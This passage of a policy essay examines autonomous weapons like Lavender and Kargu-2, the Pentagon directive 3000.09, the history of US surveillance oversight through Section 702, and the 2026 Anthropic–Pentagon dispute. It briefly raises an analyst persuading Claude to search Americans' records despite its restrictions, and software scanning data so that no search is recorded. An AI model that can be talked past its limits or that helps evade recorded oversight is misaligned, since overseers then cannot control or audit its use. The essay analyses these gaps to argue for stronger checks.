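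The panel didn't say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while operating autonomously, and it published no evidence of which mode the drones were in. The manufacturer's chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The report is decent evidence that such weapons had reached a battlefield, but poor evidence that one had killed without human approval.

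An outsider would have trouble settling the question even now, because a drone that picks its own target can leave the same wreckage as one with a pilot. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that public information doesn't always establish how involved humans were in a particular attack.

### Twenty seconds per name

Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, doesn't fire anything. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call described it as software that scored Gaza's residents by how likely they were to be militants. Their sources were six Israeli intelligence officers, all anonymous. According to these officers:

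- Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023;
- a check of a sample found that it was wrong about 10% of the time;
- officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man;
- the army allowed strikes on junior militants to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

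The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to check independently that each target met the conditions in international law. Outsiders can't verify the military's account or that of the six officers. The officers broadly agreed with one another and were describing their own work, which makes their account more credible, but they may not have known how other units used the list.

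If the officers were right, a person approved each strike, but the approval meant very little. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. About 3,700 of the names would have been wrong, and nobody can find such errors by checking only whether the target is a man. Spending half an hour on each name would have taken 18,500 hours, or under five weeks for 100 officers. An army at war could manage that, so the speed of the reviews was at least partly a choice.

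The table compares these systems with the automatic guns on many warships, which can shoot down incoming missiles by themselves while a sailor watches.

| System | Who or what picks the target | Can a person stop the attack? | Fully autonomous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drone with image lock | The pilot | Only until the link fails | No |
| Kargu-2, as the UN panel described it | The drone | Not without a link | Yes |
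| Lavender, as the officers described it | The software proposes and an officer approves | Yes | No |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | The gun | Yes, if the sailor reacts in time | Yes |

The last column doesn't reliably show how dangerous a system is. The ship's gun is fully autonomous, but few people worry about it because it shoots at missiles. Lavender had a human at every step, yet according to the officers it helped to kill a great many civilians.

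Having an officer approve targets from a list also changes what refusal involves. A soldier in Leipzig would have seen the people he was about to shoot. The officer sees one line of data at a time, supplied by a system he has been told to trust, and he may have no particular reason to reject one name rather than another. He could refuse to do the job at all, but the army could then replace him.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

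The main American policy on these weapons is an internal Pentagon rule that dates from 2012. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), covers fully autonomous weapons, including those that a supervisor can override. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

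The military must test these weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request more instructions. Lawyers must review each weapon, and operators need clear procedures for switching it off. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before the forces use them.

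Lawfare points out that the directive only determines which weapons need the extra review. It neither prohibits nor permits any particular type, though many people believe it bans some. It exempts from the review weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, if a person supervises them and they fire only at objects. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

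The directive also leaves "appropriate" undefined. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 version. In C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019), he said that the directive set out a process but didn't answer the broader question of human control, including whether a soldier must make the final decision or may just supervise. The 2023 revision didn't answer that question either. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed some of the revision's added design and review requirements but criticised its changes to definitions.

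The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons may matter most. These weapons attack only targets an operator has selected, but the directive allows software to find, prioritise and suggest those targets. Suppose a program like Lavender proposed names, an officer approved each one in 20 seconds, and a drone then flew to each target without further contact. An operator would formally have selected every target, so the drone would probably need no senior review. The program might fall outside the directive altogether, because the directive applies only to weapons.

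It's hard to tell how well the review works. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the Pentagon has shared little about how it applies the directive. Breaking Defense reports that as of 2019 no weapon had been required to go through the review. That could mean that nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous enough to need it, or that officials had waived it.

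The reviewers and the official who can waive the review all work for the Pentagon. The directive gives no role to the courts or Congress, so it offers little protection against an abuse that the department's leaders want. A president can also have the directive rewritten.

### The 2026 revision

Trump ordered a rewrite on 5 June 2026. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, his memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use. A week later, Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask what would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

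The 90 days ended in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Some revision is reasonable. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions because people still can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is. But a rewrite that clarifies the definitions could also weaken testing, which is a separate change.

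NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report, describes a revision of the military's targeting doctrine that officials approved in April without announcing it. The revision may be a better guide to what the Pentagon wants than more visible documents. It describes an expected move from systems in which a human starts each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, while warning of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. Both could be accurate, because the reply is about current practice and the doctrine is about the future.

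The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to make some of the directive's protections permanent. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, explains that the committee's draft of the annual defence bill would write the review process into law, require a way for people to intervene in or end an attack, and ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The most useful provision for a case like Lavender would require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Investigators could then see what the software had shown the officer, although they would also need to know how long the officer had spent reviewing it.

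The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. In the summer, Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate's provisions would become law. The Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds, which would weaken any testing rule that Congress passed.

Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. It was still a plan when Vincent (2026) reported on it in December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president could create the command alone but would have to notify Congress within 60 days, and the Senate would have to confirm its commander. Senators could then ask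 the nominee what would happen if the drones received an illegal order.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate one.

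The countries agreed on something weaker. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that a group of government experts now has two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Nakamitsu has a point, because the experts can build on some elements they had already agreed on, but no country has to accept the result.

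Most countries wanted a legally binding agreement. Halfway through the conference, 98 supported one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents.

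The supporters could negotiate elsewhere. When the same convention failed to ban anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s, Canada and other countries wrote a separate treaty in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. In a UN General Assembly committee, where no country has a veto, 163 countries backed a call for an instrument on autonomous weapons in October 2026. A similar treaty might make the weapons less respectable, but the countries most likely to build them could refuse to join.

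The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest. The ban on targeting people would do the most to address the fear of a ruler with a robot army, because a drone that can recognise only tanks and missiles is of little use against protesters. Such a ban would also be easier to enforce than a requirement for "appropriate" human judgment, because inspectors could check what a weapon's software recognises.

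### The case for building them

The best argument for autonomous weapons is that some attacks are too fast for people. If 50 missiles or drones reach a ship within a minute, no crew can approve each shot. Jamming may also make a weapon that needs a radio link useless during an attack. Amodei, whose company refuses to let today's models run fully autonomous weapons, accepts that such weapons may become critical to national defence.

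Autonomous weapons could also save soldiers' lives. A country with a smaller population than its enemy, as Ukraine has, can't sustain losing as many soldiers as its enemy does. But soldiers' deaths make voters less willing to support a war, so a government that loses only machines would have one less reason to avoid fighting.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might obey the law better than people do. A robot isn't frightened or vengeful, and it can wait to be shot at before it fires, because losing a robot is much less serious than losing a soldier. In a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between some of the survivors and the troops. A weapon that reliably refused illegal orders would have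 behaved better than most of the soldiers there.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, there is too little public evidence from real battles to show whether autonomous weapons harm fewer civilians than soldiers do. Armies must distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and the Red Cross warns that this is difficult with weapons whose effects are hard to predict. Second, a machine that feels no anger also feels no pity, so it would hold its fire only under rules that somebody had built into it, and the next government could remove those rules.

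### The same drone at home

Most of this case doesn't apply when the target is a country's own population. Protesters don't launch missile barrages or jam radio links, so there is nearly always time for a person to decide whether to fire. The rules on killing are also much stricter. Soldiers may generally attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, while police may normally use lethal force only to protect someone from death or serious injury. A drone that was very good at recognising enemy soldiers would still need to judge whether a person posed that kind of threat.

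This supports the distinction Amodei draws when he accepts fully autonomous weapons against a foreign invader but wants to ban them at home. But governments can blur the line. A president can describe protesters as terrorists or insurgents, and the Insurrection Act already lets him send troops into American cities in some circumstances. Software could confine a drone to an area, and Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to stay within the area that commanders intend, but a commander who intended to attack a crowd in Chicago would choose an area that included the crowd. Only a limit that the commander couldn't change, such as an off switch held by a court, would stop him.

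The existing rules are also weakest for domestic use. Directive 3000.09 binds the Pentagon but not the police or the Department of Homeland Security. The department's own AI policy forbids arrests and searches based solely on a program's output. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revised version lets the department's chief AI officer grant waivers even for prohibited uses, as long as no law, regulation or government-wide policy forbids them.

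A treaty might not close this gap. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as amended in 2001, excludes riots and other internal disturbances that fall short of armed conflict, and a march like the one in Leipzig falls well short of that. The Chemical Weapons Convention already leaves a similar gap, since it forbids soldiers to use tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it on a crowd.

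## How well existing oversight has restrained governments

Rules about armed drones restrain a government only if somebody enforces them. The best-documented test of whether anybody will is the oversight of American intelligence agencies. Congress, judges and inspectors have tried to control these agencies for half a century, and many once-secret files are now public. Because the agencies work in secret, they are also a hard test of Madison's remedy.

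### The Church Committee and the secret court

In December 1974 the New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War inside the United States. The Senate set up a committee of inquiry a month later under Senator Frank Church. In 1975 and 1976 the committee revealed that:

- the National Security Agency (NSA) had obtained copies of millions of international telegrams from three telegraph companies between 1945 and 1975;
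- the CIA had opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters between 1953 and 1973;
- the FBI had run a programme called COINTELPRO, begun in 1956, to disrupt political groups, and had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter in 1964 that he read as urging him to kill himself.

The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) summarises the committee's conclusion that the executive branch had consistently watched people without warrants because of their politics rather than any real threat to national security.

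Congress was late to investigate some of these abuses. In March 1971 antiwar activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed its files to newspapers. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, ended COINTELPRO within weeks, nearly four years before the Senate began its inquiry.

The committee's work did lead to lasting changes. Both houses of Congress created permanent intelligence committees, and in 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). To spy on someone in the United States for foreign intelligence, the government now had to show a judge probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. A new Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court would hear these applications in secret, usually from the government alone. The Chief Justice picks the court's members from among federal judges, so it meets Madison's condition about appointments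 fairly well.

Critics call the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a rubber stamp because it rejected only about a dozen of roughly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. That figure somewhat understates the court's scrutiny. Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, told Congress in 2013 that about a quarter of the applications in a three-month sample had changed substantially after the court examined them. More recently, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the judges refused an FBI surveillance technique in January 2025 for lack of probable cause. A month later they rejected a plan for collecting intelligence on drug trafficking, and approved it only after the agencies had tightened their rules.

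The court's larger weakness is that it depends on what the government chooses to tell it.

### Warrantless wiretaps and telephone records

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush's administration bypassed the FISA court. The NSA began intercepting communications between people in the United States and people abroad whom it linked to terrorism. Officials considered FISA's procedures too burdensome and claimed that the president had authority to act without them.

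The strongest resistance came from inside the executive branch. In March 2004 the Justice Department's leaders decided that part of the surveillance was illegal. The acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to approve it, and he and the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign. Bush changed the programme, but the public did not learn of it until December 2005, when the New York Times published a story it had held for more than a year at the White House's request. The newspaper's sources included a Justice Department lawyer.

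The illegal programme ended after it was exposed, but partly because Congress made much of it legal. The administration took the programme to the surveillance court, which in May 2007 insisted on approving each target. The administration complained that this created an "intelligence gap". Congress responded with a temporary law in 2007 and a longer-lasting one in 2008, which let the government choose foreign targets abroad without a separate order for each. The 2008 law also protected the telephone companies from lawsuits over their earlier help.

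The NSA had also been collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk since October 2001. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The surveillance court began approving the collection in 2006, under a law that let the government demand business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation.

The judges found serious problems in 2009. The NSA had told them that it automatically checked new calls only against numbers for which it had a reasonable suspicion of a link to terrorism, but only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on its list met that standard. Walton, who handled the case, wrote that a critical part of the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". The court imposed stricter rules for a time and let the collection go on, and the whole episode stayed secret.

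Ordinary courts could do even less. In February 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to the 2008 law because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it couldn't prove that the government had intercepted their messages. That June, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a secret order that required Verizon to hand over daily records of all its customers' calls. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it now had the proof it needed to sue.

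In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records had never been lawful, because the records of everyone's calls couldn't all be relevant to an investigation. The court didn't decide whether the collection violated the Constitution, and it left Congress time to act. The USA FREEDOM Act, passed in June, ended bulk collection that November. Telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to request them using a specific search term approved by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The Act also let that court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government, and required officials to publish its important opinions where possible.

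Ending the collection of telephone records seems to have done little harm to counterterrorism. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had changed the outcome of a terrorism investigation.

### Section 702 and searches for Americans

The 2008 law included Section 702, which has been the main subject of dispute since Snowden's leaks. Each year the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence ask the surveillance court to approve categories of foreign intelligence, such as terrorism, and the rules for collecting it. The agencies then choose the targets, who have to be foreigners abroad, and American communications companies must hand over the targets' messages. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before.

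If a target living in Karachi emails a cousin in Ohio, the government collects both sides of the conversation. An FBI agent may later search the database for the cousin's email address and read the results without a warrant. The FBI holds messages from only the 3% or so of targets relevant to its own full national security investigations, but that is still more than 10,000 targets.

An April 2022 opinion by the surveillance court shows how agents used this power. Lawfare's *FISA Court's Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* puts the number of improper searches at over 278,000. Anchorage Daily News' *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023) reports that the FBI made them in 2020 and early 2021. One analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, supposedly because foreigners were trying to influence it. The Cato Institute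 notes that Justice Department reviewers found sufficient ties to foreign influence for only eight of the search terms.

The judge, Rudolph Contreras, called the FBI's problems "persistent and widespread" and warned that he might limit how many of its staff could use the data, but he still approved its revised rules.

The official count of FBI searches for Americans then fell enormously. The first two figures below come from the news site The Record, and the rest come from ODNI.

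| Year to November | Search terms about Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

A large part of the 2021 total came from checks on possible victims of foreign hackers, so the fall exaggerates how much ordinary practice changed. The FBI also counts each search term once, no matter how often agents use it. Still, stricter rules clearly had an effect. An April 2024 law requires FBI lawyers to approve these searches in advance and agents to justify them in writing. It also bans most searches that look only for evidence of a crime. A House amendment that would also have required a warrant failed on a tie, 212 to 212. The increase in 2025 was 34%, which ODNI describes as slight.

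The Justice Department's inspector general found that 98.6% of the searches in the year to April 2025 followed the rules. At that rate, about 100 of 7,413 searches would break them.

The FBI probably didn't count every search, so oversight may have been less successful than it appeared. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, which draws on reports in Wired and the New York Times, describes a secret surveillance court ruling of 17 March 2026. Analysts had been opening a foreign target's messages and using a filter to show only those exchanged with a particular American. They hadn't treated this as a search for the American, so they hadn't obtained approval, written a justification or kept the required record. The court reportedly decided that it was a search and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters.

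Elizabeth Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement, had warned in January that the real number of searches might be much higher than the official count. The administration had to publish the ruling or a summary of its legal conclusions by 13 September but missed the deadline. In late October, two Democratic senators who said the ruling documented "serious abuses" were still demanding its release.

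### Would a warrant help?

Officials argue that a warrant is legally unnecessary, because the agencies have already collected the messages lawfully, and that requiring one would slow them down. Locke Step's commentary *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, which favours warrants, points out that courts other than the secret surveillance court have been less sure of the legal argument. An appeals court held in 2019 that searching the database raises a separate Fourth Amendment question. A judge in Brooklyn later ruled that the FBI had violated the amendment by searching for a US resident's messages without a warrant, though she let prosecutors keep the evidence.

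A warrant doesn't guarantee restraint either. The FBI obtained court orders to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign, with applications that contained seventeen significant errors and omissions. An FBI lawyer who had altered an email in the case pleaded guilty. Locke Step replies that the inspector general could find the errors only because officials had written and sworn to applications that he could check line by line. I think paperwork exists to make such checks possible, which is why an unrecorded filter is worse than a badly justified search.

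### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 expires every few years unless Congress votes to renew it. This is a check of the kind Hume described, because the executive must keep asking Congress for the power. Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026, but Congress postponed the date twice, first to 30 April and then to 12 June, while members argued about warrants.

The effort to extend Section 702 failed over a different dispute, Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no known national security experience, as acting Director of National Intelligence. AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that Pulte had used his housing post to promote dubious mortgage fraud investigations of people Trump saw as adversaries. Democrats refused to extend the law while Pulte was the choice. The House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218, with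 19 Republicans also voting no, and the law lapsed on 12 June.

The surveillance continued anyway because Congress had written a transition rule that keeps existing court orders in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court's latest approval runs to March 2027. In November the new Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that collection had not fallen substantially, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

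If Congress does nothing before then, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target it wants to watch through American companies. In 2025 it had 606 targets under such orders and almost 350,000 under Section 702. In June, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. Such an order would bring back surveillance on the president's authority alone, which the Bush administration tried in 2001.

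The administration wants Congress to renew FISA Section 702 before the new members arrive in January. Some senators hope to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that negotiators had not settled this by 18 November. More than 25 civil society groups object that attaching it would deny members a separate vote on warrants, or on whether agencies may keep buying Americans' data from brokers.

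The June vote was the kind of check Madison described. Democrats used a legal power because they feared that an official might turn surveillance against people like them. But their refusal had almost no effect on the agencies, because an earlier Congress had already softened the deadline.

### The board that lost its members

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board after the 9/11 Commission recommended it. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, for six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. It can read secret files and publish its conclusions, as it did with the telephone records, but it can't order an agency to stop a program.

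On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump returned to office, a White House official emailed the board's three Democrats asking them to resign. They refused, and Trump removed them. That left the board with one member, two short of a quorum. Two of the removed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued.

The case went to Reggie Walton, the judge who had criticised the NSA in 2009. He ruled in May 2025 that the president could not dismiss members because of how the board was designed, although the statute doesn't expressly forbid it. Otherwise, he wrote, the board's members would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", as The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* reports. An appeals court suspended his order that summer. In October it put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided whether Trump could dismiss a member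 of the Federal Trade Commission.

It is unclear whether the board had regained a quorum by late 2026. Felten can't return to his old seat whatever the courts decide, because his service could have lasted only until January 2026 at the latest (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). A president can therefore keep a member he removed off the board if the case outlasts the member's service, even if the courts rule against him. The board only weakly met Madison's condition about legal powers, and whether it met his condition about independence turned out to depend on an unwritten assumption.

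### Did the checks work?

On an optimistic reading, oversight has restrained governments, though slowly. COINTELPRO and the bulk collection of telephone records both ended, and the FBI's recorded searches fell by more than 99%. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026) calls Section 702 the "most overseen" tool for collecting foreign intelligence. Few governments have published as much about their own misconduct as the United States has.

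The pessimistic reading starts from how long the public had to wait.

| Practice | Hidden from the public for about | How the public learned | Outsiders who already knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA copying of telegrams | 30 years | Senate inquiry and press reports | Hardly anyone |
| COINTELPRO | 15 years | Burglary | A few officials, in vague terms |
| NSA wiretaps without warrants | 4 years | Leaks to the New York Times | A few leaders in Congress and the surveillance court's presiding judge |
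| Bulk telephone records | 12 years | Snowden's leak | The court from 2006, and the intelligence committees |
| Improper FBI searches | 2 to 3 years | Publication of the court's opinion | The Justice Department, the court and Congress |

The last column suggests that after the reforms of the 1970s, judges and some members of Congress knew about practices that almost no outsider had known about before. Secrecy kept them from telling voters. They usually let the practice continue under tighter rules, and large changes came when the public found out.

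The best evidence that oversight can work as Congress intended is that official reviewers and a published opinion revealed the FBI's improper searches without a leak. Snowden deserves some of the credit, since his disclosures led to the law on publishing opinions. The March 2026 ruling is evidence on the other side, because officials missed the legal deadline and reporters had to find out what the ruling contained.

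Neither reading can include a count of the cases that matter most. Some officials must have dropped illegal plans because they expected a judge or inspector to object, and those plans left little trace. Some abuses may also have stayed hidden. The record is good evidence that oversight can correct a programme once people know about it, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they find out.

### The people AI might replace

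Several of these checks depended on an insider who could have kept quiet. Comey refused to approve a programme, and a Justice Department lawyer talked to a reporter. Snowden had worked as a systems administrator, a job that gives junior staff access to many secrets.

In August 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said that the agency planned to cut its systems administrators by about 90% and automate their work, so that fewer people would have access to secrets. He was trying to prevent another leak, which is a reasonable aim for a spy agency. But cutting these jobs also removes people who might expose a crime. The plan needed only the ordinary software of 2013.

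Senior officials' power to refuse is safer for now, because the law still requires a person to sign. Lower-level reviewers are more likely to be replaced by software. An FBI lawyer who spent ten minutes on each of the 7,413 search terms in 2025 would need about 1,240 hours, which is less than a year's work. If AI agents proposed a million searches a day, reviewing each for ten minutes would take more than 20,000 full-time lawyers, so the FBI would probably let software approve most of them.

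Software could improve some checks. The inspector general found the FBI's auditing office understaffed, and an AI auditor could read every justification instead of a sample. Expiry dates, published statistics and yearly court approval don't require anyone to leak. But all of these checks depend on people keeping honest records, and the filters show how a search can go unrecorded without anyone deleting anything.

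AI makes that problem harder. The present rules are designed for an agent searching for a particular American, but a model could scan the whole database and flag Americans as suspicious without anyone entering a name. Officials might then report very few searches in a year when software had examined every message. Congress could prevent this when it next renews Section 702 by defining a search as any process that singles out an American's messages, whether a person or a program runs it.

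## Whether a company can restrain a government: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, a government supplier, refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude AI models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Congress had not set these limits. The government responded by trying to exclude the company from all federal work, and two courts then disagreed about whether it could.

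### A contract with two exceptions

Most of the facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out what neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version built for national security work. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

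The military's terms were looser than the public's. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but had always excluded the two disputed uses.

Those exclusions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. It couldn't read what the military typed into Claude Gov or switch the model off. Claude's training might make it refuse some requests, but if an analyst had persuaded it to search Americans' records in bulk, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a leak, as Microsoft did with the Israeli army.

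In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the undersecretary handling the talks, traded drafts by email from December until early March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

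Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would ever hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. He refused publicly on 26 February.

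### The president's order

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some others had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have barred a caterer at an army base from paying for a Claude subscription.

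Agencies obeyed within days. The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs stopped using Claude, and the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

The formal designation followed on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it the next day. Michael had given the reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, in which he called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" that might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. On the morning of 4 March, however, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

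The military also kept using the models it had called a threat. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Claude supported American operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. This is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, though it doesn't prove that the Pentagon's fears were insincere, because an army can't replace its software immediately.

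### A supplier's veto

The Pentagon has a good argument even if Anthropic means no harm. Commanders plan around their equipment and need to know that it will work. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. During a missile attack, waiting for an answer could take too long.

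Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that judges may review claims about national security. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

That uncertainty came to seem real to the Pentagon when an Anthropic executive asked a defence contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* quotes the appeals court's account that officials feared the software might stop working and endanger troops. Lin noted that the record didn't show what had worried the executive, and that Amodei had assured the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic didn't object to that use.

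Anthropic's case rests on two arguments of unequal strength. Its argument against autonomous warfare is about reliability. Anthropic trained Claude, knows a lot about how the model fails, and says it isn't ready to choose whom to kill. This is similar to a helicopter manufacturer refusing to certify its aircraft for icy weather.

The argument about surveillance is more political. Anthropic says the law has not caught up with what AI can do with purchased data. It also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. The gap in the law is real, but a private company would be filling it with a limit that Congress considered but did not enact.

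The unpredictability of AI models helped both sides' arguments. At the appeals court in May, two of the three judges suggested that it gave the Pentagon a reason to see a risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao said, "This is a fundamental black box." Anthropic would agree, and would argue that this is also a reason not to let AI models aim weapons.

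The two sides were closer on authority than their language suggested. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions and can choose its suppliers, and Lin held that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. The two sides mainly disagreed over what else the government could do to a company that said no.

### Two statutes with similar wording

Hegseth had used two laws at once, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Both laws let officials exclude a "supply chain risk" from sensitive procurement, but they define the risk differently.

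| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
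| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Lin's court dealt with the first law and the two social media posts. She had suspended all three measures on 26 March, less than a month after Trump's order. In August she struck down the designation, reasoning that a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms isn't an adversary planning sabotage.

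She also found that the evidence no longer supported the government's technical case. Anthropic can't access or alter a model after delivering it. Unlike an ordinary software update, a new version of Claude replaces the old one entirely, and the Pentagon tests each version before using it. By the time Lin ruled, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that officials no longer trusted the company.

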